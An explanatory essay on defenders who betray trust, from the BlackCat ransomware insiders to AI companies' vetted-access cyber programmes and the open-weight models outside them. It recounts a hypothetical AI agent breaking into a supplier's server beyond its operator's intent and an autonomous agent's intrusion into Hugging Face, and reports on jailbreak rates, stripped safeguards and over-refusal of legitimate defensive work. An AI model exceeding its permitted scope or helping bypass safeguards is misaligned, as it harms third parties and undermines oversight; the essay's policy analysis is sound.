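# When trusted defenders turn harmful, and what that means for defensive AI

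## What it means for a trusted defender to turn harmful

A trusted defender is a person, organisation or AI system that holds a dangerous capability because somebody expects it to use that capability for protection. Examples include a police officer with a firearm and a security company that breaks into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points before criminals do. A trusted defender turns harmful when it causes the kind of harm that the trust existed to prevent. Police forces, hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies have long faced this problem. It now matters for AI too, because some AI systems can find software flaws and use them to break in, and their developers reserve the strongest versions for defenders they have vetted, under schemes known as trusted access.

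In 2023, three Americans who worked for companies that help ransomware victims carried out ransomware attacks of their own. The court papers in the case are unusually detailed.

### The BlackCat insiders

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files, and often copies them too, so that attackers can demand money for restoring the files and keeping the copies private. One such program, BlackCat (also called ALPHV), hit more than 1,000 victims worldwide, according to the Justice Department's April 2026 press release *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Its developers maintained the software and a hidden website called the "panel". Outside partners, called affiliates, broke into networks and typically kept 80% of any ransom, while the administrators took the other 20%. Victims who wanted to bargain did so in a chat on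 the panel, sometimes through a hired negotiator.

Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin were negotiators of this kind at DigitalMint, a Chicago firm. Ryan Goldberg worked at another company, Sygnia, where he managed incident response, the work of containing break-ins and repairing the damage.

Martino ran two schemes, described most fully in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts he agreed to when he pleaded guilty. In one, which began in April 2023, he sold his clients' secrets. He typed offers into a chat that DigitalMint and the client could read, while using a hidden second chat to tell the attackers how much the client's insurance would cover and how much the client would pay. Negotiating for a hospitality company in September 2023, he wrote in the open chat that $17 million would put the company out of business and that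 $1 million was a very serious offer. In the hidden chat, he had already told the attackers to "keep denying our offers" and to bring up the insurance policy, which they did. The company paid about $16.5 million.

In the other scheme, Martino, Martin and Goldberg attacked five companies directly. In May 2023 Martino obtained an affiliate's login to the BlackCat panel and shared it with the other two. The sums below come from the proffer, and the locations come from the October 2025 indictment of Martin and Goldberg, whose text appears in Frank on Fraud's *Ransomware's Inside Job* (2025).

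| Victim | Attack in 2023 | What the insiders did | Ransom paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | April | Martino negotiated for it and informed the attackers | $26.8 million |
| Hospitality company | September | The same | $16.5 million |
| Financial services company | October | The same | $25.7 million |
| Retail company | October | The same | $6.1 million |
| Medical company | October | The same | $213,000 |
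| Medical device maker, Florida | May | All three attacked it | $1.27 million |
| Pharmaceutical company, Maryland | May | The same | None |
| Doctor's office, California | June or July | The same; demanded $5 million | None |
| Engineering company, California | October | The same; demanded $1 million | None |
| Drone maker, Virginia | November | The same; demanded $300,000 | None |

Prosecutors put the demand on the Florida device maker at about $10 million in the indictment and $1.38 million in the proffer, but they gave the same figure in both for what it paid. A Justice Department official said at the sentencing that the men caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office, which had refused to pay.

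The hacking paid badly compared with the betrayal. Three professionals with a working ransomware kit got one payment from five attempts, while Martino's five clients paid about $75.3 million in total. Nobody has established how much of that he caused, since the clients already faced ransom demands and might have paid heavily anyway. The proffer describes his own takings from both schemes only as "millions of dollars". Still, the trust of the people he worked for seems to have been more valuable to him than any technical skill.

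Martino admitted that the three began using ransomware "in or around 2022", but the first victim in the proffer dates from April 2023. The last dates from that November, a month before the FBI seized several BlackCat websites. The next visible event came well over a year later, on 3 April 2025, when the FBI seized cryptocurrency at Martino's home. CyberScoop's *Former incident responders sentenced to 4 years in prison* reports that both employers said they dismissed the men after federal authorities alerted them. The employers' own controls apparently caught none of it, and prosecutors did not explain in their sentencing announcements what first led them to the men. Goldberg flew to Paris ten days after the FBI interviewed him in June 2025, and police arrested him that September when he landed in Mexico City.

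All three pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to extort, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Goldberg and Martin received four years each. Martino received 70 months in July 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. By then, the authorities had seized $10 million of his assets.

### The basic terms

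Vetting means checking someone's identity, past record, employer and purpose before granting them access. Martino evidently passed vetting by both DigitalMint and BlackCat's developers. DigitalMint told CyberScoop that it had run background checks in line with industry standards (*Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*). According to the indictment, BlackCat's developers recruited and vetted each affiliate before handing over the software.

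A licence is permission to practise that an authority outside the employer grants, usually after an examination, and can suspend. Doctors need one, but ransom negotiators seem to have had nothing comparable, since DigitalMint said after the arrests that it was working with the US Department of Homeland Security to create a registry of them, according to The Record's *Ransomware incident responder gave info to BlackCat cybercriminals during negotiations, DOJ alleges*.

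Revocation means withdrawing access granted earlier. DigitalMint suspended Martino's access to its systems on the day it heard from the Justice Department, but by then two years had passed since he betrayed his first client. When he was released on bond, he agreed not to work in the cyber industry, though neither measure could remove his knowledge of how victims bargain.

A dual-use capability can be used for both attack and defence. The ransomware analyst Allan Liska told The Record that criminals have all the tools the security industry uses to test its clients, and that many people in security have access to the criminals' tools. The standard example is an exploit, a program or method that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A tester may need a working exploit to convince a sceptical client that a flaw is real, and a thief can use the same exploit to break in. Examining the exploit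 doesn't reveal which of them has it, so much depends on knowing the person.

Access can be revoked only while somebody still controls it. BlackCat's administrators ran the panel that affiliates worked through, and an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account. But nobody can withdraw access to an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download and run, once people have copies.

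### Four ways in which trust fails

Infiltration means seeking a trusted position with harm already in mind, while drift means taking one in good faith and becoming harmful afterwards. The BlackCat conspiracy seems to have involved both, though deciding which term fits each man is harder than it looks.

Goldberg is the more likely case of drift. According to court records described in CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat*, he told the FBI that a co-conspirator had recruited him to "try and ransom some companies", that he did it to get out of debt, and that his share was $200,000. As a suspect, he had reasons to present himself as a follower who needed money, but nobody has suggested that he joined Sygnia to rob anyone.

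Martino looks more like an infiltrator. CyberScoop reported from court records that he was already engaged in crime when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, and the Justice Department says Martin was hired after the conspiracy had begun. DigitalMint says both men had ties to ransomware schemes before they joined. But Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at the large contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and the public record contains no evidence that he took the DigitalMint job to get access to the clients he later betrayed. Perhaps he drifted while working in the profession and was something close to an infiltrator by the time he joined DigitalMint, in which case the right word depends on whether one means the profession's trust or the employer's.

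The distinction matters because a background check can only find what already exists when someone is hired. An infiltrator has something to hide by then, even if a routine check misses it, but a defender who later drifts may not.

In coercion, somebody forces an unwilling defender to do harm. A blackmailer may threaten an engineer with exposure, or a government may order a company to hand over its tools. The BlackCat papers contain no known instance of coercion. Goldberg's debts put some pressure on him, but by his own account he accepted an offer, and nobody threatened him. Unlike drift, coercion may leave a person's loyalties unchanged, so that person would pass a test of character, perhaps rightly.

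A leak happens when a capability or secret reaches outsiders through a trusted holder, who may have meant no harm. For example, a thief steals a laptop, or a subcontractor shares a password. For its clients, DigitalMint was such a holder. They trusted it with their insurance limits, which reached the attackers through the firm, though nobody accuses it of knowing. Martino's messages were therefore both a betrayal on his part and a leak through DigitalMint. Anyone who approves organisations and lets each one choose its own people takes on both risks.

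AI systems add a failure that fits none of these well. For example, an operator might tell an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of actions with little supervision, to prove that a company's network is secure. The agent then breaks into a supplier's server because the evidence it needs is there. It is pursuing its assigned task by means the operator would have ruled out if they had thought to, and nobody has planted, recruited or threatened it. The fault lies in the goal or in the lack of written limits.

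Something similar has already happened in the real world. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intrusion into its production systems that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end", as it reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the models were its own, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. OpenAI had deliberately loosened one category of guardrail, the restrictions on what a model will help with, and guardrails of the same category then hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The models were not defending Hugging Face, so they only loosely match the imagined agent. The difficulty with the investigation is another example of dual use, since a defender analyzing an attack has to ask for much the same things as an attacker.

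### Two hard cases

Organisations pay penetration testers to break in. The contract sets the scope of the test, including which buildings or systems they may target, by what methods, and on which dates. Has a tester who goes beyond that scope turned harmful?

A 2019 case in Iowa, retold on the podcast Darknet Diaries, shows the risk of concluding too quickly that a defender has turned harmful. The state's court administration had hired a security firm to test its courthouses, and a county sheriff had two of the firm's testers arrested at one of them. They were jailed largely because the contract was badly drafted and the state and county disagreed about who could authorise the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges in early 2020. The two men had caused none of the harm that courthouse security exists to prevent, so by the definition used here they had not turned harmful.

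A tester who knows that a hospital's patient records lie outside the contract, and copies them anyway out of curiosity, has drifted, even if he never sells them. If a tester instead mistypes an address and knocks a stranger's server offline, he has done real damage, but he has not turned harmful, because it was a mistake. A breach of scope is therefore evidence that something may be wrong, but it counts as turning harmful only when it leads to harm and results from a choice, a pressure or a faulty goal.

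The other hard case is an official who obeys. Suppose a police officer lawfully holds a tool for breaking into phones, and a superior orders the officer to use it on a journalist without the legally required warrant. Within the police force, obeying may look like good service and refusing like insubordination. If the officer would lose their career by refusing, it is fair to say they were coerced. But the company that supplied the tool trusted the force rather than the individual officer, and the force has turned harmful, which no background check on the officer would have revealed.

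A test based on whether the order was illegal is too easy to escape, because a government can change the law and issue the same order the next day, and the journalist is no better off. Judging by harm avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide what the tool was for, and the buyer and the seller may not agree.

### What one case can establish

The BlackCat case shows that people in protective jobs can turn harmful. It also shows in some detail how this happened, including the use of a hidden chat window. It does not show how common the behaviour is.

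To calculate how often trusted defenders turn harmful, we would need to know how many did so over a given period and how many could have. Three offenders are known in this case, but the court papers don't say how many negotiators and incident responders were working in 2023. Three may also be an undercount, because only Martino and the attackers could see his side conversations. A negotiator who did the same without drawing the FBI's attention would look exactly like an honest one. CyberScoop calls the case extreme and rare, which may well be true, but its article gives no count to support this. Publicity, on the other hand, can make such cases seem more common than they are, because stories about defenders who rob their clients spread much further than stories about negotiations that went properly.

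Early impressions from inside a firm are not much better evidence of how common such harm is. In mid-2025 DigitalMint's president described the suspected misconduct as isolated, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Whether Negotiator Took Slice of Hacker Payments* (2025). That October a grand jury indicted a second negotiator from the same firm, but the second case doesn't show that the behaviour is twice as common. Goldberg said that one of the others had recruited him, and the three shared a single login, so they are closer to one event than to three. Measuring how often vetted and licensed people cause harm requires counting everyone in the group, including those who do no harm.

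## The case for giving vetted defenders the strongest AI tools

Two AI developers have acted without waiting for such a count. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each began to give vetted defenders AI abilities that they refuse to other users. Neither company sets out its reasons as a formal argument, but their announcements, read alongside earlier work by policy researchers, amount to one:

1. Attackers will soon have AI tools similar to the best ones that exist today.
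2. Defenders gain more than attackers do from a head start with such tools.
3. Few vetted users turn harmful.
4. The developer can catch those few in time.
5. Vetted defenders should therefore have the strongest tools first.

### Who defends which premise

Both companies argue that attackers will catch up. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many models with strong hacking skills, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available from different providers. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could already surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that these abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. If so, a company that refuses everyone will not keep these tools from criminals for long, and in the meantime it keeps them from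 people who obey the rules. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) was calling the time left before attackers catch up a "defender's window".

Both companies sell these tools, so the forecast suits them. But one of their critics holds a view that supports it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who doubts much of what Anthropic says about its work, flatly denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company's restricted model finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, attackers may already be nearly as well equipped as defenders. That would make the defenders' task more urgent, but access to this particular model would give them little of a lead.

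Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, so the claim that defenders benefit more needs support. Anthropic argues that the same capabilities that make a model dangerous also make it valuable for repairing old software and writing new software with fewer flaws. The defenders' advantage seems to come from finding flaws first. If the maker of an operating system finds and repairs a flaw before an attacker does, every customer who installs the update is protected, and an attacker who discovers the flaw a month later can use it only against the rest. If the attacker finds it first, every customer stays exposed until somebody notices. A head start of a few months could therefore do lasting good, provided that makers repair the flaws they find and customers install the updates.

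Neither company gives much support for the claim that few vetted users turn harmful. Neither Anthropic's launch page nor OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the August announcement of its current tiers, includes an estimate. In that announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks, from human misuse and from model misbehaviour, but says getting them to defenders is crucial. It seems to rely more on the benefits being large than on the harm being rare. That may be a sound judgement, but nobody outside the company can check it without knowing the rate of harm.

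The number of harmful cases depends on a scheme's size as much as on the rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one approved organisation in a thousand turned harmful each year. A scheme with 50 members would then average one case every twenty years, while one with 2,000 members would average two cases a year.

Developers may be able to catch the few who misuse these models because the models run on servers the developers control. OpenAI's controls include identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements, and it announced that from 1 September individual members would need a physical security key to log in. Anthropic requires member organisations to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. In the BlackCat case, DigitalMint could not see the hidden chat in which its negotiator betrayed clients. By contrast, an AI company that keeps records can,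 in principle, read every request a member sends to the model, though it cannot see what the member does with the answer. People have already used Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, without authorisation.

### Differential access

Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, developed a more general version of this argument in *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report published before either company opened its scheme. The report is about differential access, the strategy of shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers.

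Ee and colleagues object that developers usually decide whether to release a capability by asking how people could misuse it, and seldom ask which defenders could use it safely. The result may be what their report calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get the capability anyway, by using open models slightly behind the best ones, stealing it, or building their own, while defenders go without. The report offers developers three approaches that form a continuum based on how dangerous the capability is.

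| Approach | Suitable for | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Verified users, often in tiers | Slow and costly to run, for defenders too |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities, such as those that would let minor criminals attack like a state | A select few under continuous monitoring | Most defenders go without |

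To choose among them, a developer first tests the model. Ee and colleagues suggest using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0, for no cyber skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then judges possible recipients by their criticality (how much other people depend on them) and their maturity (how well they protect themselves and how ready they are to use AI).

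Those two measures yield three types of defender who deserve priority. *Keystone defenders*, such as Apple, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, are both critical and mature. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many energy and water companies, matter just as much to the public but have few specialists. *Force multipliers* are less critical but skilled enough to improve everyone's security. Independent security researchers are the main example.

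The water company may need help more than Apple does, but its access would be easier to steal. Ee and colleagues recommend that nobody receive advanced abilities without meeting basic security standards, and they suggest reaching weaker organisations largely through the firms that sell them security products and services. The water company would then get the protection while a better-guarded firm held the tool.

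One of the report's four example schemes, "dual-use authorization for security researchers", shows how managed access would work in practice. A researcher finds a possible flaw in a free program that thousands of companies use. The people who look after the program have a pile of such reports and can't tell which are urgent. A working exploit would show them that this one is. Under the scheme:

- Ordinary users get a model with a filter that blocks requests for working exploits.
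- The researcher proves their identity when signing up and agrees to detailed logging of what they do.
- They prove it again each time they want the advanced functions, and the filter then lets their requests through.
- The developer watches the logs for signs of misuse, including by a thief who has taken over the account.

Such a scheme might cover tens of thousands of people. It needs a filter that accurately recognises dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Governments may also need to promise that developers and researchers who stay within agreed limits will face no legal penalty. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that competition could weaken the monitoring. Security firms hold their clients' secrets and may not want an AI company to store them, so developers competing for these customers have a reason to offer less monitoring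 than their rivals.

Another of the four schemes would bring together a small, trusted group of keystone defenders to find and fix flaws in the software they make. Anthropic's first programme closely resembled this scheme, and OpenAI's was closer to the one for researchers.

### Anthropic's few and OpenAI's many

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving 11 launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model. The company did not plan to release the model to the public because it had proved so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source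 software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

Membership grew quickly. In June, the company admitted organisations from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) put the total at more than 200 companies and governments, and described two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to join.

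OpenAI had started earlier and aimed for wider access, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February as a pilot for people and teams who could verify their identity. By May, the programme had three levels, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals, although the safeguards still blocked requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview a more permissive model for authorised break-in tests.

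In August OpenAI reorganised access under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier and a Red tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into refusals from all the leading models. To measure how much each tier reduced these refusals, OpenAI wrote a set of requests for the most sensitive kinds of security work and counted how often a model carried them out.

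| Access, August 2026 | Intended users | Intended work | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | General work; filters block many security requests, including some legitimate ones | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Most approved defenders | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | Approved specialists | Advanced research into flaws, confirming that an exploit works, authorised security tests | 95.0% |

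The gap between Blue and Red is so wide because a model's restrictions come in two layers. Blue removes the filters around the model but leaves in place the model's trained tendency to refuse. Red members use a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, that OpenAI trained to refuse less. Admission to Blue therefore gives members fairly little additional access to the most dangerous capabilities, and the more important decision about whom to trust is whom to admit to Red.

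Red members mainly gain permission, because most of the skill is already available in a model that the public can use with filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at some specialised tasks, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On the harder of two tests of building exploits, the standard model with Blue access did best.

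By September, thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Anthropic and OpenAI accept much the same premises but disagreed about how fast risk and benefit grow with membership. Anthropic's early partners make software that a large part of the world runs on, and one repair by Microsoft can protect more people than a thousand by small firms, which favours admitting few members. OpenAI stressed that attackers also target small utilities and local governments, which Microsoft's repairs do not fully protect. Each new member makes some of those places safer but also adds a party that might turn harmful or leak.

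The two have since become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security teams, and its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers to replace them. The details below come from Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

*Defense Access* is open to regional hospitals, town utilities, small security firms, volunteers who maintain free software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications within days. *Red Team Access* also allows authorised break-in tests, but it is open only to organisations, and approval takes a few weeks. It still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or mass disruption, such as launching ransomware. *Specialized Access*, which now includes the existing Glasswing members, has the fewest restrictions.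 It is for organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

Anthropic also tested multi-stage attacks. The public model refused at the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, while Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34, the same success rate as the model with no safeguards. The test differs from OpenAI's, so the percentages are not comparable, but both companies loosen safeguards most between the tiers for everyday defence and authorised attack. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could apply for Red, whereas Anthropic excludes individuals from the equivalent tier. An Anthropic support page now lists Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's latest restricted model, among those available in every tier.

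While Anthropic was widening access, OpenAI placed tighter limits on its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, the first to reach the level of hacking skill that OpenAI's risk rules call "Critical". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with stronger safeguards and kept its most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security, and conceded that the limits would stop some legitimate defensive work.

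Holding back Astra's full abilities is what Ee and colleagues would advise, since their scheme narrows access as capability rises. The decision fits less well with the argument for trusted access. If attackers will soon have tools as good as Astra, the 2,000 organisations that OpenAI had already approved should have its full abilities now. By holding back, OpenAI showed that it did not yet fully trust its own vetting and monitoring with such a capable tool.

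On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI also promised $1 billion over six months to what it calls frontline defenders: water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The pledge covers cheaper access to Daybreak, along with training and technical help, and starts in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit against OpenAI's own products. The figure therefore reflects what the company would have charged and probably overstates what it will spend. Still, the recipients are the critical but poorly equipped defenders whom Ee and colleagues worried about. OpenAI is also reaching them through more than 35 products and services from partner companies, much as that report recommended.

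### What defenders have gained

Before Glasswing began, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. About six weeks into the project, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that it and roughly 50 partners had found.

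OpenAI has published fewer totals but similar examples. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and Google has issued a fix. It also reports more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. In a testimonial that OpenAI published, a manager at the security firm SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to finish after weeks of occasional effort.

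Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and here the record is much patchier.

| Programme | Flaws found | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 | At least 129,000 verified, over 33,000 of them high or critical | Fewer than half of those surveyed said how many they had patched |
| Anthropic's public ledger, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 marked as fixed |
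| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, 65 open-source projects | 1,885 | 661 patches written, 458 accepted |
| Firefox 150, April 2026 | Not separately reported | 271 shipped |

The survey figures come from Todd, the ledger figures from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the Patch the Planet figures from OpenAI's *Daybreak*, and the Firefox figure from the website devtake. The survey and the ledger are separate datasets, so dividing the 217 repairs by the 129,000 flaws would not give a valid repair rate.

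These numbers would be better evidence if they came with a comparison to what the same teams would have found using public models, and a count of the attacks prevented. Schneier's doubts about the first point remain unanswered. On the second, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. Defenders may have fixed the flaws first, or attackers may never have bothered with most of them. In VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026, attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, roughly the same share as for flaws in general, which makes the second explanation at least plausible.

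### If repair is the bottleneck

Critics often say that trusted access solves the wrong problem. Defenders already knew about more flaws than they could repair, and a tool that finds thousands more may only add to the backlog.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. It wrote in May that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Anthropic said in October, when it launched a broader programme to help infrastructure and open-source software, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

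The queue grows because AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the steps that follow. Somebody has to check that a reported flaw is real and tell the software's maintainers privately. The maintainers must write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else, and publish it. Then users have to install it. Ee and colleagues say the whole process takes weeks or months when it goes well, and years when it doesn't.

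Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger and marked 15 more as fixed, or about 215 findings a day against one repair every four days. The true repair rate is probably higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and VulnCheck's own list of 442 catalogued flaws is twice as long as the ledger's list of repairs. But even ten times as many repairs would leave most of the new findings unfixed.

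More than 1,600 of the findings are now labelled "duplicate", up from two in September. VulnCheck sees this as a sign of delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and repair the flaw. If that explains most of the duplicates, others have already fixed some of the flaws in the apparent backlog. It also means that other people are finding the same flaws within months, presumably with other tools. This is some of the better evidence that attackers could find them too, which makes slow repair more dangerous.

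One response is to pass findings on faster. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic began in October that sends the model's reports to open-source projects that sign up, without a human checking them first. This removes a delay at Anthropic by moving the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Early results from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, are not encouraging. Of 34 published reports, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet answered nine.

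OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, does more work before maintainers see a finding. Experts check the model's findings, then write and test a repair. Maintainers have accepted 69% of the patches, and the accepted patches equal about 24% of the issues found, which is far higher than the ledger's rate. But the project is about a twentieth of the ledger's size and uses scarce experts, so it may not keep that rate if it grows. Accepted patches also have to reach users. The results do suggest that maintainers can handle AI's findings when they come with a decent repair.

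The objection is weakest when the finder owns the software. Mozilla makes Firefox, so it could fix the flaws that Mythos found without having to persuade an outside volunteer to do it. It was able to fix 271 of them in a single release, and browsers usually update themselves. This is the best reason for starting with keystone defenders, as Anthropic did. A stronger model is much less useful to a researcher who searches other people's code, until somebody pays for the repairs. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since in August *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

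The objection also doesn't apply to defensive work other than repairing flaws. Trusted access would have helped the Hugging Face investigators whom guardrails hindered in July, even if no more flaws were ever patched. Much of the work that Daybreak Blue and Defense Access permit is of this kind.

Where flaws do need repairing, though, a backlog is dangerous if the wrong person gets hold of it. By 2 November Anthropic had made public 7,349 of the ledger's findings, leaving more than 30,000 that most other people did not know about. Each Glasswing partner presumably has its own list. An attacker with such a list would not need a model like Mythos to find a way in, so the people who can read it hold a dangerous capability, which grows whenever flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

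## The case against relying on a trusted group

Two companies chose who holds those lists of unrepaired flaws and the models that produced them. Some critics of that arrangement say far more people should have the strongest tools, because attackers will get them anyway. Others say that nobody should have certain tools, or that nobody should have them yet, because one failure could be permanent and no outsider can overrule the companies and governments in charge.

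### Defenders outside the gate

Giving access only to trusted defenders leaves other defenders out, and even supporters of this approach dislike that result. Shaun Ee led the 2025 report on differential access, and in *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) he and his co-author still favour restricting the most dangerous models for a while. But they concede that this divides AI "haves and have-nots", and that outsiders then struggle to check what developers say about their own models. They also note that Anthropic's first partners were mostly large American firms.

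Both companies have admitted many more members since then, but gaps remain. A freelance researcher in Nairobi whom local banks pay to attack their websites, for example, could apply for OpenAI's Red tier but not for Anthropic's equivalent. OpenAI's aid for poorly equipped defenders starts in the United States, so it wouldn't reach her at first. Criminals can target the same banks without applying to either company.

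Members can also lose access through no fault of their own. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Both models returned on 1 July. One day after the restriction began, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the US government could not take away from foreign defenders who had downloaded it.

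*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes several other advantages of open weights for defenders. An organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular job, and count on it staying the same. A security firm may value that privacy more than a slightly more capable model, and it can't lose access through a mistaken account ban.

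Z.ai made the wider argument, which also suits its business, in August when it launched a stronger model, GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, not be controlled by a few closed-model companies.

### Models that refuse less

Critics of restriction also say that it burdens the wrong people. Honest users meet refusals, while attackers switch to a model that answers.

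Scale AI, a company that tests models for their developers, has measured part of this difference. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the company's September comparison of six models. Testers used 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker skill, from scouting a target to stealing data, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up. An AI judge recorded a violation whenever an answer was aimed at attack and specific enough to act on.

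An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every leading closed model, meaning one that runs only on servers its developer controls, stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

The difference is large, but it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Scale did not name the models, so others cannot repeat the comparison. The 44% figure comes from only one open model, so it may not hold for others. The AI judge decided whether an answer looked usable, without establishing whether the code worked.

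Testing with a single message is probably the bigger limitation. Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into pieces that each look harmless and use models as agents that write and run code. A closed model that refuses a blunt request might still help with the pieces, so its compliance rate in real use could be higher than 1%.

For open models, though, 44% is probably too low. An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again, which is how AISI got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. Anyone who has the model's files can also retrain it to stop refusing. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed.

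*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but AISI's experience with other open models makes the result easy to believe.

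### How far open models lag

A willing model is dangerous only if it is also skilled. Researchers usually express the difference in skill between open and closed models as a lag, meaning how long ago the best closed models matched today's best open model.

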